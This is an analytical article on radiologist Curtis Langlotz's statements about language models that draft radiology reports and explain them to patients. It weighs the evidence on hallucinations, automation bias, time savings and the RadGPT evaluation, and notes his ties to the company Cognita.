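# Curtis Langlotz on the reliability and safety of language models in clinical use

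## Who Curtis Langlotz is and how his view of language models took shape

Curtis P. Langlotz is a radiologist and AI researcher at Stanford University, where he directs the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI). He was the 2024 president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Since early 2023 he has spoken and written often about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially about how they could draft the reports that radiologists sign and explain those reports to patients. The difficulty with both uses is that LLMs write fluent text that is sometimes false.

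In an interview with Thomas (2024), in *Clinical translation of machine learning for medical imaging*, Langlotz recalled taking his first AI class as a Stanford undergraduate in the early 1980s and loving the subject immediately. He then earned a master's degree, a medical degree and a doctorate in medical information science, all at Stanford, according to *Curtis Langlotz*, a biography from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He told Thomas that ideas about what AI might do for medicine were "very abstract and distant" at that time. He trained as a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, stayed on its faculty for 20 years and returned to Stanford in 2014, according to a career summary by the journalist Christine Book (2024). The Meeting Lab's *Curtis LANGLOTZ*, a speaker's biography, dates the AIMI post to 2018, and Hardner (2026), in *Can AI Solve Radiology's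 Efficiency Crisis?*, still gives him that title in July 2026.

In early 2024 Langlotz was still reading chest X-rays two shifts a week. Long before ChatGPT, he was working on radiology reports. He wrote a book on how to write them and led the work on RadLex, a standard vocabulary for radiology. By his own account, quoted in Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post*, he has believed since the 1980s that a human and a machine together do better than either alone.

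### Radiology reports and the models that write them

In a radiology report, a radiologist describes a scan and sums up what it means. *Chatbots in Radiology* divides the report into the indication (why a doctor ordered the scan), the findings (what the radiologist saw) and the impression (what the findings mean, sometimes with advice on what to do next). *The augmented radiologist* describes the report as the official interpretation of the examination. Other doctors act on it, often without studying the images.

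Radiologists write for those doctors. Langlotz told Book that this is a good reason for the complex terminology, but it makes reports hard for patients to understand, and patients now read them too. US law gives patients digital access to their whole medical record, and *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes them getting reports in near real time. Patients can therefore receive a report before any doctor has explained it.

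An LLM writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Langlotz described the training to Book as a game that the computer plays with itself, in which it takes a very large amount of text, hides a word and tries to guess what is missing. Each guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers, and after enough rounds the guesses become good.

That procedure does not check sentences against the patient. Suppose a model writing a report on an abdominal scan has reached "The gallbladder is". In most of the reports it learned from, the next word is something like "normal", so "normal" is a good guess, even for a patient who had the gallbladder removed years ago. The false sentence reads just like a true one. Radiologists and computer scientists call a statement a hallucination when the image, report or record does not support it. The opposite failure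 is an omission, a finding that should be in the text but is missing. Omissions can be harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to doubt. Developers now train models further on graded answers and give them documents to work from, which can make false statements rarer, but the models still write by predicting the next word.

How much harm a model's error can do, and who can catch it, depends on what the model starts from. Some models rewrite a radiologist's report on a scan in plainer words. Anyone who understands both versions can find the model's errors by comparing the two, but the patient usually can't, because they don't understand the original. The model also repeats any mistake the radiologist made, in language the patient finds easier to believe.

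Other models write the report from the image, so there is no earlier text to check it against. *Merlin*, a paper Langlotz co-wrote, describes one such model for abdominal CT scans. Merlin is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Its image network reduces a scan of about eight million points to a grid of 490 positions, each described by 2,048 numbers. Another layer converts those numbers into a form that a language model can take in. The language model, a version of Llama 2 already trained on radiology reports and clinical notes, writes the report section by section, prompted each time with the name of an organ system.

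If those 490 positions hold no usable information about a small tumour, the language model will still write a passage on the liver, and probably a normal-sounding one. Only someone who reads the scan again will know that the tumour was missed. The Merlin team had to do much the same to judge its model's output. It compared the generated findings with a radiologist's and marked each phrase as correct, mischaracterised, falsely present or wrongly absent.

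The two kinds of model can have the same product name. RadGPT, the tool from Langlotz's group, explains existing reports to patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* describes a different system, also called RadGPT, that outlines tumours on CT scans and writes reports about them.

### The first statements on generative AI

ChatGPT had been public for about three months when Stanford HAI asked its leading faculty what generative AI would do to their fields. Langlotz's answer, an essay titled "Upending Healthcare, from Patient Care to Billing", appeared in HAI's *Generative AI* in March 2023. He hoped that specialists would be able to read an AI summary of a new patient's case before the first meeting. During the visit, a chatbot would help with diagnosis and the choice of treatment while another model drafted the clinic note. Models would also improve scheduling and billing codes,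 and explain the care plan to the patient at the right reading level. He did not list drafting radiology reports, although he is a radiologist. Langlotz also reported his group's work on artificial medical images, which can supplement real ones when training data for a disease is scarce.

Langlotz ended the essay by warning that generative AI's trouble with facts is "particularly problematic in medicine, where inaccuracies can cause serious harm". He gave incorrect differential diagnoses (the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms) and invalid scientific citations as recent examples. His group was working towards "an accuracy that is suitable for safe clinical use", but he did not quantify that accuracy or say who would check the output in the meantime. He also did not mention bias, which Fei-Fei Li and Russ Altman both raised in the same collection.

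By the autumn his worries had changed. *Stanford Medicine* magazine asked the six leaders of RAISE-Health, a Stanford initiative on responsible AI in health that had started in June, what made them optimistic and what deserved more attention. In the resulting article, *Cautiously optimistic*, Langlotz was most hopeful about combining notes, lab values, images and genomic tests, and, as a radiologist, about reducing medical errors and finding disease early. He had also become more definite about language models. In March he had said that a model "could" generate explanations for patients, but now he said that language models "can help them understand their health information". The risks he named were bias from the training data and the chance that busy clinicians would have no time to act on the information AI gave them.

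Langlotz's answer does not mention factual errors. It is only three short paragraphs, so the omission proves little by itself, though Lloyd Minor, the dean of the medical school, pointed out in his own few lines that errors in health care can have life-altering consequences.

Langlotz's fullest forecast that year was an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, "The Future of AI and Informatics in Radiology: 10 Predictions", which he also discussed in an RSNA podcast episode, *Future of AI and Informatics*. *The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology* lists the ten headings in order. In the second, Langlotz predicted that virtual assistants would draft reports, a use missing in March, and relieve burnout among radiologists. Further down the list, he predicted that LLMs would transform patients' understanding of radiology and that highly sensitive AI would reduce the need for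 humans to interpret images at all.

Reed Smith's *Two radiology luminaries opine on the future of AI and imaging informatics*, a law firm's summary of the editorial, describes the working day Langlotz envisioned. Each study arrives in the queue with the patient's history summarised, the organs measured, the abnormalities highlighted and the report drafted. The radiologist then corrects and finalises the draft, by voice or by clicking on the image and picking from a list of suggested findings. Langlotz held that the radiologist's role would remain essential, but allowed that AI might someday replace human review of some images, such as screening mammograms.

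None of the ten headings is about false statements in generated text. The one on regulation is a prediction that reform will speed up AI. The closest any of them comes to mentioning a risk is the promise that a very large, widely available image database will "unleash unbiased AI".

Langlotz became RSNA president at the society's meeting in November 2023. Book interviewed him afterwards, and the interview appeared in January 2024. Langlotz said that technologies "coming very soon" would draft a report "much as a human radiology resident would do" and free radiologists to spend time with colleagues. He also said LLMs could bring patients and radiologists closer together by rephrasing reports for patients. When Book asked what concerned him most, Langlotz said it was the workforce. Falling payments, rising volumes and a shortage of radiologists were causing burnout, which he said AI might help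 to reduce.

He said that developers had sometimes built algorithms because the data happened to be available or because the product could make a splash. He also thought that medicine had yet to have its "ChatGPT moment", since nobody had trained a medical model on nearly as much data. The essay of ten months earlier had closed with a warning about factual errors and had not mentioned drafting. Now he described drafting as imminent, and accuracy appeared only once, in a list with ethics, fairness and utility, among the things that RAISE-Health would have to assess.

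His other remarks from that winter were similar. In *My Turn*, his president's column for RSNA, he wrote that "AI can now draft reports automatically" and named no risk of error in the drafts or the explanations for patients. In February he told Thomas that drafting was his current favourite use of AI in imaging. He did promise that a forthcoming talk would cover "some of the pitfalls to watch for", but he didn't say which.

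The comparison with a resident, a doctor in specialist training, recurs in all three places. A resident's draft is safe to use because a senior radiologist looks at the same images before signing and learns over time what that resident tends to miss. An AI draft is safe on the same terms only if the radiologist keeps checking the images just as carefully. But the more carefully the radiologist checks, the less time the draft saves, and it was meant to save time. Langlotz did not discuss this tension in the interview or the column.

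### His interests

Langlotz has founded several health technology companies. The best documented is Montage Healthcare Solutions, which Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, bought in 2016.

Langlotz has a more recent tie to report drafting through Cognita, which lists him on its *About us* page as one of three advisers. Cognita makes vision-language models that generate draft results from scans, and it describes this as building on work its founders began together at Stanford. Langlotz is not a founder, but he has worked closely with them. Akshay Chaudhari, a co-founder, runs the Stanford lab with which Langlotz was developing a model to be trained on the hospital's entire archive of images and reports. Langlotz described this to Thomas as "probably the most exciting work" of his own group. Cognita's founders are also among his co-authors on the Merlin paper. Cognita does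 not say on its page whether its advisers hold shares or receive payment.

On 17 November 2025, Radiology Partners (2025), a US practice with more than 4,000 radiologists and over 55 million imaging studies a year, announced that its technology division, Mosaic, had acquired Cognita. The price was $80 million, according to the headline of Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M*. Cognita's models are already used in Mosaic Drafting, which drafts preliminary results from X-rays and head CTs for physicians to review and confirm, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*.

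Five weeks after that announcement, Langlotz released a paper he wrote alone, *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025). It treats drafting reports and explaining them to patients as separate applications and estimates the time each would save over five years. Drafting cuts interpretation time by 20% in the central estimate, and explanation cuts the time radiologists spend communicating with patients by 30%. Radiologists spend two thirds of their day performing and interpreting studies and only 0.2% talking to patients, so drafting alone would save roughly 13% of all working hours and explanation alone less than 0.1%. That makes drafting the more commercially valuable application. The 20% is partly Langlotz's own judgement. He cites a published productivity gain of 15%, for plain X-rays only, and assumed that CT and MRI would do better. Because this estimate matters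 so much to companies selling drafts, measurements by people with no tie to such a company deserve more weight.

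## Reports drafted by AI: factual errors and the radiologist's check

### From the image to the signed report

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, built its own model to draft reports on plain X-rays. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the process from the taking of the X-ray to the radiologist's signature on the report.

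When the X-ray is complete, a server collects the new images, one earlier study for comparison, and a few lines of text giving the procedure, the reason for it, the name and age of the earlier study, and the radiologist's name. Software tiles the images into one square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the new ones on the right and the old ones on the left. An image network and a small language model, paired much as in Merlin, turn the image and text into a draft report, typically in three seconds. The radiologist opens a template in the usual dictation software, finds the draft there, checks it against the images, edits it and signs it, after which other doctors treat every sentence as the radiologist's own.

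Tiling the images into one square can cause omissions, because each image is shrunk to fit and a hairline fracture that is visible at full size may no longer be visible. The text that accompanies the images can cause false findings. If the reason given for the X-ray is "pneumonia", the model is more likely to report pneumonia, whatever the lungs look like.

Swapping "left" and "right" in a sentence changes its meaning but leaves it just as fluent. According to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a report that puts a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on the wrong side can lead to an intervention on the wrong side of the chest.

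Models can invent comparisons with earlier scans because they learn from radiologists' reports. Many patients have had earlier scans, so radiologists often write "unchanged" or "no significant interval change", and a model can repeat the phrase for a patient with no earlier scan. The Northwestern model receives at most one earlier study, so any trend it describes over several years is a guess.

Editing a draft can also introduce errors. A radiologist who corrects a sentence in the findings may forget to correct the sentence in the impression that depended on it, and many doctors read the impression first.

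### Langlotz's case for drafts

Langlotz usually compares an AI-drafted report to a resident's draft. In his December 2025 workforce paper, he extended the comparison, saying that drafting tools could do the work of a trainee in practices that have none.

In July 2026 Langlotz contrasted AI-drafted reports with the older kind of radiology AI, which marks suspicious spots on a scan or moves urgent scans up the queue. He told Hardner that the older tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are true. He said reporting tools save time in much the same way as ambient scribes, the software that listens to a clinic visit and writes the note, because the doctor "doesn't have to start with a blank page".

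An AI-drafted report also contains detections, such as "small left effusion", and a radiologist has to decide whether each one is true, just as with a mark on the image. Negative findings such as "no fracture" need checking too. But the draft replaces dictation the radiologist would have done anyway, so it saves time if checking it takes less time than dictating.

The comparison with scribes is also weaker than it sounds, because a doctor can check a scribe's note against their memory of the conversation they just had, while a radiologist who opens a draft before studying the scan has nothing to check it against yet.

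### An early attempt to reward correct facts

Langlotz was working on false statements in generated reports well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he and colleagues trained a network to write the impression of a chest X-ray report from the findings, and about 30% of its summaries contained factual errors or inconsistencies. In a 2019 follow-up, *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues, with Langlotz as last author, judged that these errors made such a system unusable in practice and tried to reduce them.

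Part of the problem was that researchers scored summaries by how many words they shared with the radiologist's version. In one example, the radiologist had reported a pneumothorax. A summary stating that there was none scored 0.77 because nearly all the other words matched, while a correct summary in different words scored 0.44.

The team therefore added a score for facts. A program called CheXpert went through both summaries and recorded whether each item on a list of findings, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, was present. The factual score was

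s = (findings on which the two summaries agree) ÷ (findings checked)

so a missed finding cost as much as an invented one. In training, the model wrote a summary with some randomness in the choice of words and earned a reward:

r = λ₁ × (word overlap) + λ₂ × s

The two λs set how much each part counted. Training made the summary more probable if it scored higher than the one the model would have written by always choosing its most likely next word, and less probable if it scored lower. The team also kept some ordinary next-word training so that the text stayed readable.

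The factual F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed and invented findings, rose from 55.9 to 64.5 on reports from Stanford and from 69.3 to 74.8 on reports from Rhode Island Hospital. Rewarding word overlap alone had raised the Stanford score to 63.2, so much of the gain came from the change in training method rather than from the fact check.

Two radiologists then compared summaries of 50 reports without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the new model's summary at least as correct as the human one in 72% of comparisons and less correct in the other 28%. Compared with the older model's summaries, the new model's were more often judged more correct than less correct (31% to 14%), but also more often less fluent than more fluent (33% to 7%), so a draft that reads well is not necessarily more accurate.

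The older model also tended to invent comparisons. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, often regardless of the findings, while radiologists wrote it in 17%. The new training reduced the model's rate to 24%.

CheXpert recorded only whether a finding was present, so a summary that moved an effusion from the left lung to the right would not have lost marks for the error. This model also worked from a radiologist's text without the scan, which is easier than drafting a report from the image.

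### The recommended safeguards

By 2024 the models were far larger but still made factual errors. In their 2024 review, *Best Practices for Large Language Models in Radiology*, Bluethgen, Van Veen, Langlotz and colleagues called plausible but incorrect statements "arguably the biggest hurdle" to using LLMs in radiology. They added that the models cannot reliably convey how confident they are. A radiologist therefore can't tell from the wording which sentences of a draft most need checking.

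The remedy they recommend most strongly is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches trusted documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. If the prompt contains the guideline on lung nodules, the follow-up advice in a draft is more likely to match it. Retrieving the patient's earlier reports should likewise help the model base comparisons on actual prior findings. But retrieval doesn't help when the model fails to detect a nodule, because nothing in the draft prompts a search for it.

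Bluethgen and colleagues also suggest asking a model to reason step by step, which can improve the answer and lets the user follow the intermediate steps. But the model generates those steps too, so they can also be wrong. If the image network fails to capture a tumour, the model will reason as if the scan showed none.

Another technique is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This removes occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, has a similar weakness. Bluethgen and colleagues expect low values to suit most radiology tasks, where consistent wording matters more than variety. But for the patient without a gallbladder, "normal" may still be the most likely word, and a low temperature then makes the model more likely to write it.

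Further training on radiology reports can improve a model's performance on radiology tasks, but models also learn to write "unchanged" from those reports. If a hospital runs an open model on its own computers, no company can alter the model without notice. This helps prevent new errors from such changes, but it doesn't correct the errors the model already makes.

All of these leave some errors for the radiologist to find, and Bluethgen and colleagues tell users to evaluate the output critically. They say much less about whether people can keep doing so. They list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that one should have corrected, with other biases that they think better training data and alignment can partly reduce. Better data may reduce the number of errors in the drafts, but it won't make a radiologist look harder for those that remain.

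### Why the check can fail

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the clearest measurement, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a rating for each image that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten suggested ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

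The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which is a high error rate for a product in clinical use. The radiologists also received a single rating rather than a written report. Fluent, assured prose might make automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

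In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, argue that plausible errors are a distinct risk because they can fool even experts and get past safeguards designed for obvious faults. A model that makes fewer harmful errors than an older device could therefore still lead to worse outcomes for patients. For drafted reports, a low error rate isn't enough if the remaining errors are the ones radiologists tend to miss before signing.

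### Time and errors when radiologists use drafts

At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they had the model. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, close to the 15% that Langlotz cites for X-rays. The margin of error was wide, at 21.5 seconds either side of the 29.4-second reduction. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no such change, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation, but the study was not randomized. Several authors also reported patent applications.

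Before signing, the radiologists made edits that came to 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were surely stylistic.

Errors in the signed reports did not measurably increase. Colleagues rated 800 reports without knowing which half had been written from AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the drafted reports and 16 of the earlier reports written without drafts. These results are reassuring about common errors but less so about rare, serious ones, because 400 drafted reports is a small sample for detecting them and a correction depends on someone noticing the mistake.

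Another part of the study gives an idea of the errors radiologists had to catch in the drafts. For 11 weeks, software searched the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without showing its alerts to clinicians. It raised 78 alerts, but in 22 cases the radiologist's final report described no pneumothorax. It also missed 9 of the 33 cases that met the team's criteria and had led to a call to the patient's doctors. In those nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax, though the radiologists had described all but one as small, suspected or uncertain.

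Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that AI drafts saved time. Their study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, followed 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's chest X-ray separately, one with a draft and one without. Drafts cut the average reporting time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, or 18.3%, and raised the quality score experts gave the reports from 4.12 to 4.36. A senior radiologist then revised every report before it went out, a second check that a radiologist working alone doesn't have.

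Time savings outside clinical care vary more widely. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a test on 758 chest X-rays in which AI drafts cut five radiologists' reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 chest X-rays with and without a model's suggestions. Writing time fell by only 7.8% with the suggestions, which could be chance, though those who accepted them most readily saved up to 27%. Report quality held steady in that small test, but the link between ready acceptance and saved time is worrying, because a radiologist with automation bias would also accept suggestions readily and finish early.

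Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. In one study, editing AI-written impressions took longer than the radiologist baseline (18.3 seconds compared with 12.2). In a large study of chest X-ray reports written by AI alone, readers marked missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%.

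The clinical results from Northwestern and China are only for plain X-rays. Langlotz expects larger savings on CT and MRI, where a report covers far more images and a full check takes longer, so the X-ray results can't be applied directly to those scans.

### Is a human plus a machine better than either alone?

In 2017, amid predictions that AI would replace radiologists, Langlotz tweeted that it would not, but that "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". In January 2024 he told Book that the fears had proved unfounded. In his president's address to the RSNA that December, which Antonopoulos reported for the society's *Daily Bulletin*, he said that humans and machines together are better than either alone. The reason he gave the *Washington Post*, which Stanford DBDS quotes, is that AI is "a different kind of intelligence" rather than a better one.

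Unlike the tweet, which is a forecast about jobs, the address makes a claim about performance, and that claim needs its own evidence. The reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes. If people and models make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. At Northwestern, radiologists reported the nine pneumothoraxes that the drafts had missed, and the alert software picked up a large one that a preliminary reading had missed in an emergency patient. The hospital had sent the patient home, and called them back six hours later, when a senior radiologist reviewed the image.

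To benefit, though, the radiologist has to know when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the radiologist alone is right in 80. The radiologist overrules the model 15 times, correcting 5 errors and replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 cases right, which is better than the radiologist alone but worse than the model alone.

In *Curtis P. Langlotz’s responses to interview questions from Tal Behar*, an undated interview for a precision medicine conference, Langlotz stood by the tweet but said that AI alone had outperformed AI plus a physician in some recent studies. He mentioned one on difficult differential diagnoses and a similar one in radiology, without naming either. He said such results "often are due to suboptimal collaboration" and that there is much to learn about how people and AI should work together.

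Langlotz may well be right, and the mammography experiment shows how badly people can use a machine's advice. But unless he specifies beforehand what good collaboration looks like, he can blame any defeat of the human-machine pair on bad collaboration, which makes his claim impossible to disprove. Patients' care also depends on how well people and machines work together at their own hospital, even if better collaboration is possible.

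Most drafting studies can't show whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone, because they compare radiologists with and without drafts but don't test the model by itself. Bai and colleagues also tested the model by itself. In 30.4% of cases, at least three of their expert raters preferred the unedited AI report to the unaided junior radiologist's. That figure rose to 54.3% when a junior radiologist had edited the draft. The pair seems to have done better than either alone, as Langlotz would predict. However, the model was small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger one would leave a junior radiologist fewer errors to correct and more correct findings to change by mistake.

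In the workforce paper, Langlotz assumes that within five years AI could remove the need for a radiologist in half of mammogram readings and 40% of X-ray readings, by picking out images that are almost certainly normal. No one would check the AI's reading of those images. He cites evidence that such a system, with radiologists reading the rest, can match or improve on the accuracy of radiologists alone.

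## RadGPT: explaining radiology reports to patients

### Who reads the report first

A radiologist checks a drafted report for errors before anyone else sees it, but an explanation written for a patient may not get that check. US patients have access to their reports under the 21st Century Cures Act, whose Final Rule has required immediate release since early 2021, according to RSNA's *Radiology Adjusts to The 21st Century Cures Act*.

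Pollock, Buckner Petty and colleagues (2024) studied outpatients at three campuses of one large academic health system in *Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports Before and After Implementation*, published in the American Journal of Roentgenology. The study covered about 1.19 million examinations, according to HealthDay's *Cures Act Tied to Quicker Release, Access of Imaging Reports* (2024). The system held each report for 36 hours until the end of 2021, then released reports as soon as they were final from 1 January 2022. The median wait before a patient opened a report fell from 47.3 hours to 8.9, and the share that patients opened before the ordering doctor rose from 18.5% to 44.0% (Imaging Technology News, 2024). In August 2026, Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) gave 44% as the share that patients "now" view before the ordering doctor, although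 the figure describes 2022.

So 44% is not a current national figure. The researchers also timed doctors by when they acknowledged a report in the electronic record, so a doctor who had already heard the result by phone could still be counted as seeing it after the patient. These limitations less easily explain the jump from one year to the next in the same hospitals. AuntMinnie's *Post Cures Act, outpatients access radiology reports faster* describes a follow-up on the same two years, in which Pollock's group added nearly 243,000 examinations of inpatients and emergency patients and again found that patients got to their reports much sooner after the change.

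Some of these patients already ask a chatbot what the report means. Morris Panner, who runs the imaging software company Intelerad, told Imaging Technology News that he had loaded his own scan results into one, partly to spare his physician the trouble. The response was that he looked fine in general but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. A tool that explains reports is therefore an alternative to general chatbots as well as to the patient's own guesswork, so it could be worth having even if it sometimes made mistakes.

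Langlotz argues for such a tool because doctors don't always have time to go through a report line by line. He said in Stanford HAI's *New Large Language Model Helps Patients Understand Their Radiology Reports* (2025) that patients who understand their records "are going to get better care and will ask better questions". It is easy to believe that they will ask better questions, but better care is a claim about health outcomes, and he offered no evidence for it there.

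### From a signed report to an explanation

Sanna Herwald, a Stanford resident, led the work on RadGPT, and Langlotz was the senior author of the paper, which appeared in the Journal of the American College of Radiology in June 2025. In the study, RadGPT used only the impression section of each report.

RadGPT first extracts concepts (medical terms and findings that a patient may want explained) from that text. The team took five from each report. An LLM then explains each concept in plain language, and the system adds questions that a patient might ask about it, with answers. According to Allegretto, in *'RadGPT' may help patients understand radiology reports*, the team tried generating the questions with a fixed template, which gives every concept the same form of question, and with the LLM itself. The LLM also wrote three questions and answers about each report as a whole, using the impression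 without the extraction step.

In November 2025, Langlotz described a version of RadGPT in Stanford University's *Academic institutions are where most of the progress will be made*. This version shows patients their report with the complex terms turned into links. Clicking on a term starts a conversation with a chatbot.

Accounts of the paper differ on which language model RadGPT uses. Stanford HAI presents RadGPT as a new language model developed by Stanford radiologists, and Radiology Business' *'RadGPT' system improves radiology report readability and is ready for 'immediate' use* describes it as trained on report impressions from 2012 to 2020. Allegretto describes a concept extractor joined to an existing LLM, which the article calls "ChatGPT-4", presumably OpenAI's GPT-4. Allegretto's account is much more plausible, because there were only 30 of those impressions, far too few to train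 a language model, and the team also tested the system on them. If RadGPT did run on GPT-4, its fluency and medical knowledge came from OpenAI's training, and Stanford contributed the structure around the model. The November 2025 chatbot may run on a newer model.

RadGPT's structure has an advantage over asking an LLM to rewrite the whole report, because a rewrite can leave out a sentence. RadGPT keeps the radiologist's text on the screen and explains parts of it, so patients can still see and ask about a finding that the system fails to explain. The list of topics also comes from the radiologist's words.

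Extraction can introduce errors, though. If an impression reads "no evidence of pulmonary embolism", the extracted concept is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and an accurate explanation will mention that it can be fatal. Unless the system also keeps the word "no", the patient will get an accurate but frightening explanation of a condition the radiologist has ruled out.

HAI gives the example of a knee MRI report describing "mild intrasubstance degeneration of the posterior horn of the medial meniscus". The medial meniscus is a C-shaped pad of cartilage on the inner side of the knee, and the posterior horn is its back end. Intrasubstance degeneration is wear inside the pad that, unlike a tear, has not reached the surface. In HAI's plain version, the meniscus is a cushion in the knee that has gone a little flat, like a pillow, but can still function.

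That is a good explanation, and most patients would be glad to have it. It leaves out which meniscus is worn and where. It also omits that the cartilage isn't torn, which is probably what a patient with a sore knee most wants to know. The explanation adds the phrase "still can function," but the radiologist described only how the cartilage looks, not how well it works. The addition is a fair inference for mild wear, but it comes from general knowledge about knees and could be false for a patient whose knee keeps locking. Strictly speaking, it is a hallucination, though most doctors wouldn't call it one, so any claim about how often such a tool hallucinates depends on how strict the raters were.

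Langlotz said that "the constraints we've put on the system" had made the chatbot safe, without saying what they were. The kind of constraint matters. If the chatbot could only choose among answers that a doctor had read beforehand, it could not say anything new. An instruction to stick to the report would be a much weaker constraint, because a model usually, but not always, follows its instructions.

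### What a test on 30 reports can rule out

Herwald's team ran RadGPT on 30 impressions from CT, MRI and X-ray reports, which gave 150 concepts with an explanation for each, and 390 question-and-answer pairs. That total fits if there were three pairs per report (90), as Allegretto has it, and two per concept (300), presumably one with a template question and one with a question from the LLM. HAI's summary mentions three pairs in connection with the concepts, but three per concept would make 450.

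One board-certified radiologist and four radiology residents rated the explanations, questions and answers. The explanations averaged 4.8 out of 5. Half of them received the top rating, and 95% averaged 4 or higher. Questions from the LLM scored 2.9 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the template questions, while the answers to the two kinds of question were rated nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.6 out of 5. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for answers and explanations, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

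The other 5% of explanations, seven or eight of the 150, averaged below 4. According to Radiology Business, no answer contained information that patients could misconstrue in a way that would affect their safety or care. The paper concluded that the material posed a low risk and was, in the vast majority of cases, ready for immediate use "without further human curation". Herwald was more cautious when speaking to Stanford HAI, calling RadGPT a promising tool that might educate patients directly "after further testing and validation".

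Herwald's caution fits the numbers better. Suppose that the raters found nothing harmful in any of the 150 explanations, and that a share p of all the explanations RadGPT would ever write is harmful. If the explanations are independent of one another, the chance of drawing 150 harmless ones in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

Finding no harmful explanations in a sample of 150 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000. At that rate, a sample of 150 would have about a 5% chance of containing no harmful explanations. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance would be 47%.

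The explanations are not independent, either. Five of them come from each report, and a report with odd phrasing or a rare disease may trip the model several times. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

effective sample = 150 ÷ (1 + 4ρ)

Here ρ runs from 0, when explanations from the same report are no more alike than explanations from different reports, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. At ρ = 0.2, the 150 explanations provide as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. At ρ = 1, they provide only as much as 30, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Nobody has published a value of ρ for RadGPT. The true rate may be far below these limits, but 30 reports are too few to show it.

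The evaluation had two limits that a bigger sample would not have fixed. All five raters were doctors, who are badly placed to judge whether a patient could misconstrue a sentence because they already know what it is supposed to mean. They also rated only finished explanations and answers to questions that a template or the LLM had supplied, not open conversation. A patient who clicks on "meniscus" can go on to ask whether to cancel a skiing holiday or stop taking a painkiller, and the report contains no answer to either question.

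### "Isn't prone to hallucinations"

In November 2025, Langlotz called the chatbot version of RadGPT "a safe tool that isn't prone to hallucinations". The published test supports a narrower claim, that five doctors found no dangerous answers in material generated from 30 reports.

A few months later, The Lancet Digital Health published *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review of a much larger body of evidence, covering 38 studies in which LLMs had rewritten radiology reports for patients. Langlotz is the last of its 18 authors. He commented on the draft and, like the others, approved the final text, so the wording may not be his, but he put his name to the conclusions.

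The studies in the review produced 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the simplified versions at 4.04. Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but were less sure about giving them to patients. Their ratings averaged 3.79 for agreement that a report had no potential for harm and 3.93 for suitability for release, each from a handful of studies.

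In thirteen studies that counted errors of any kind, including inaccurate, missing and invented information, the pooled rate was 7.2% of simplified reports (margin of error 5.1% to 10.0%). The pooled rate of clinically significant errors, those that could change a patient's care, was 0.9% (0.6% to 1.5%), from only two studies. The raw count for errors of any kind was 353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5%. The pooled rate is higher because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would.

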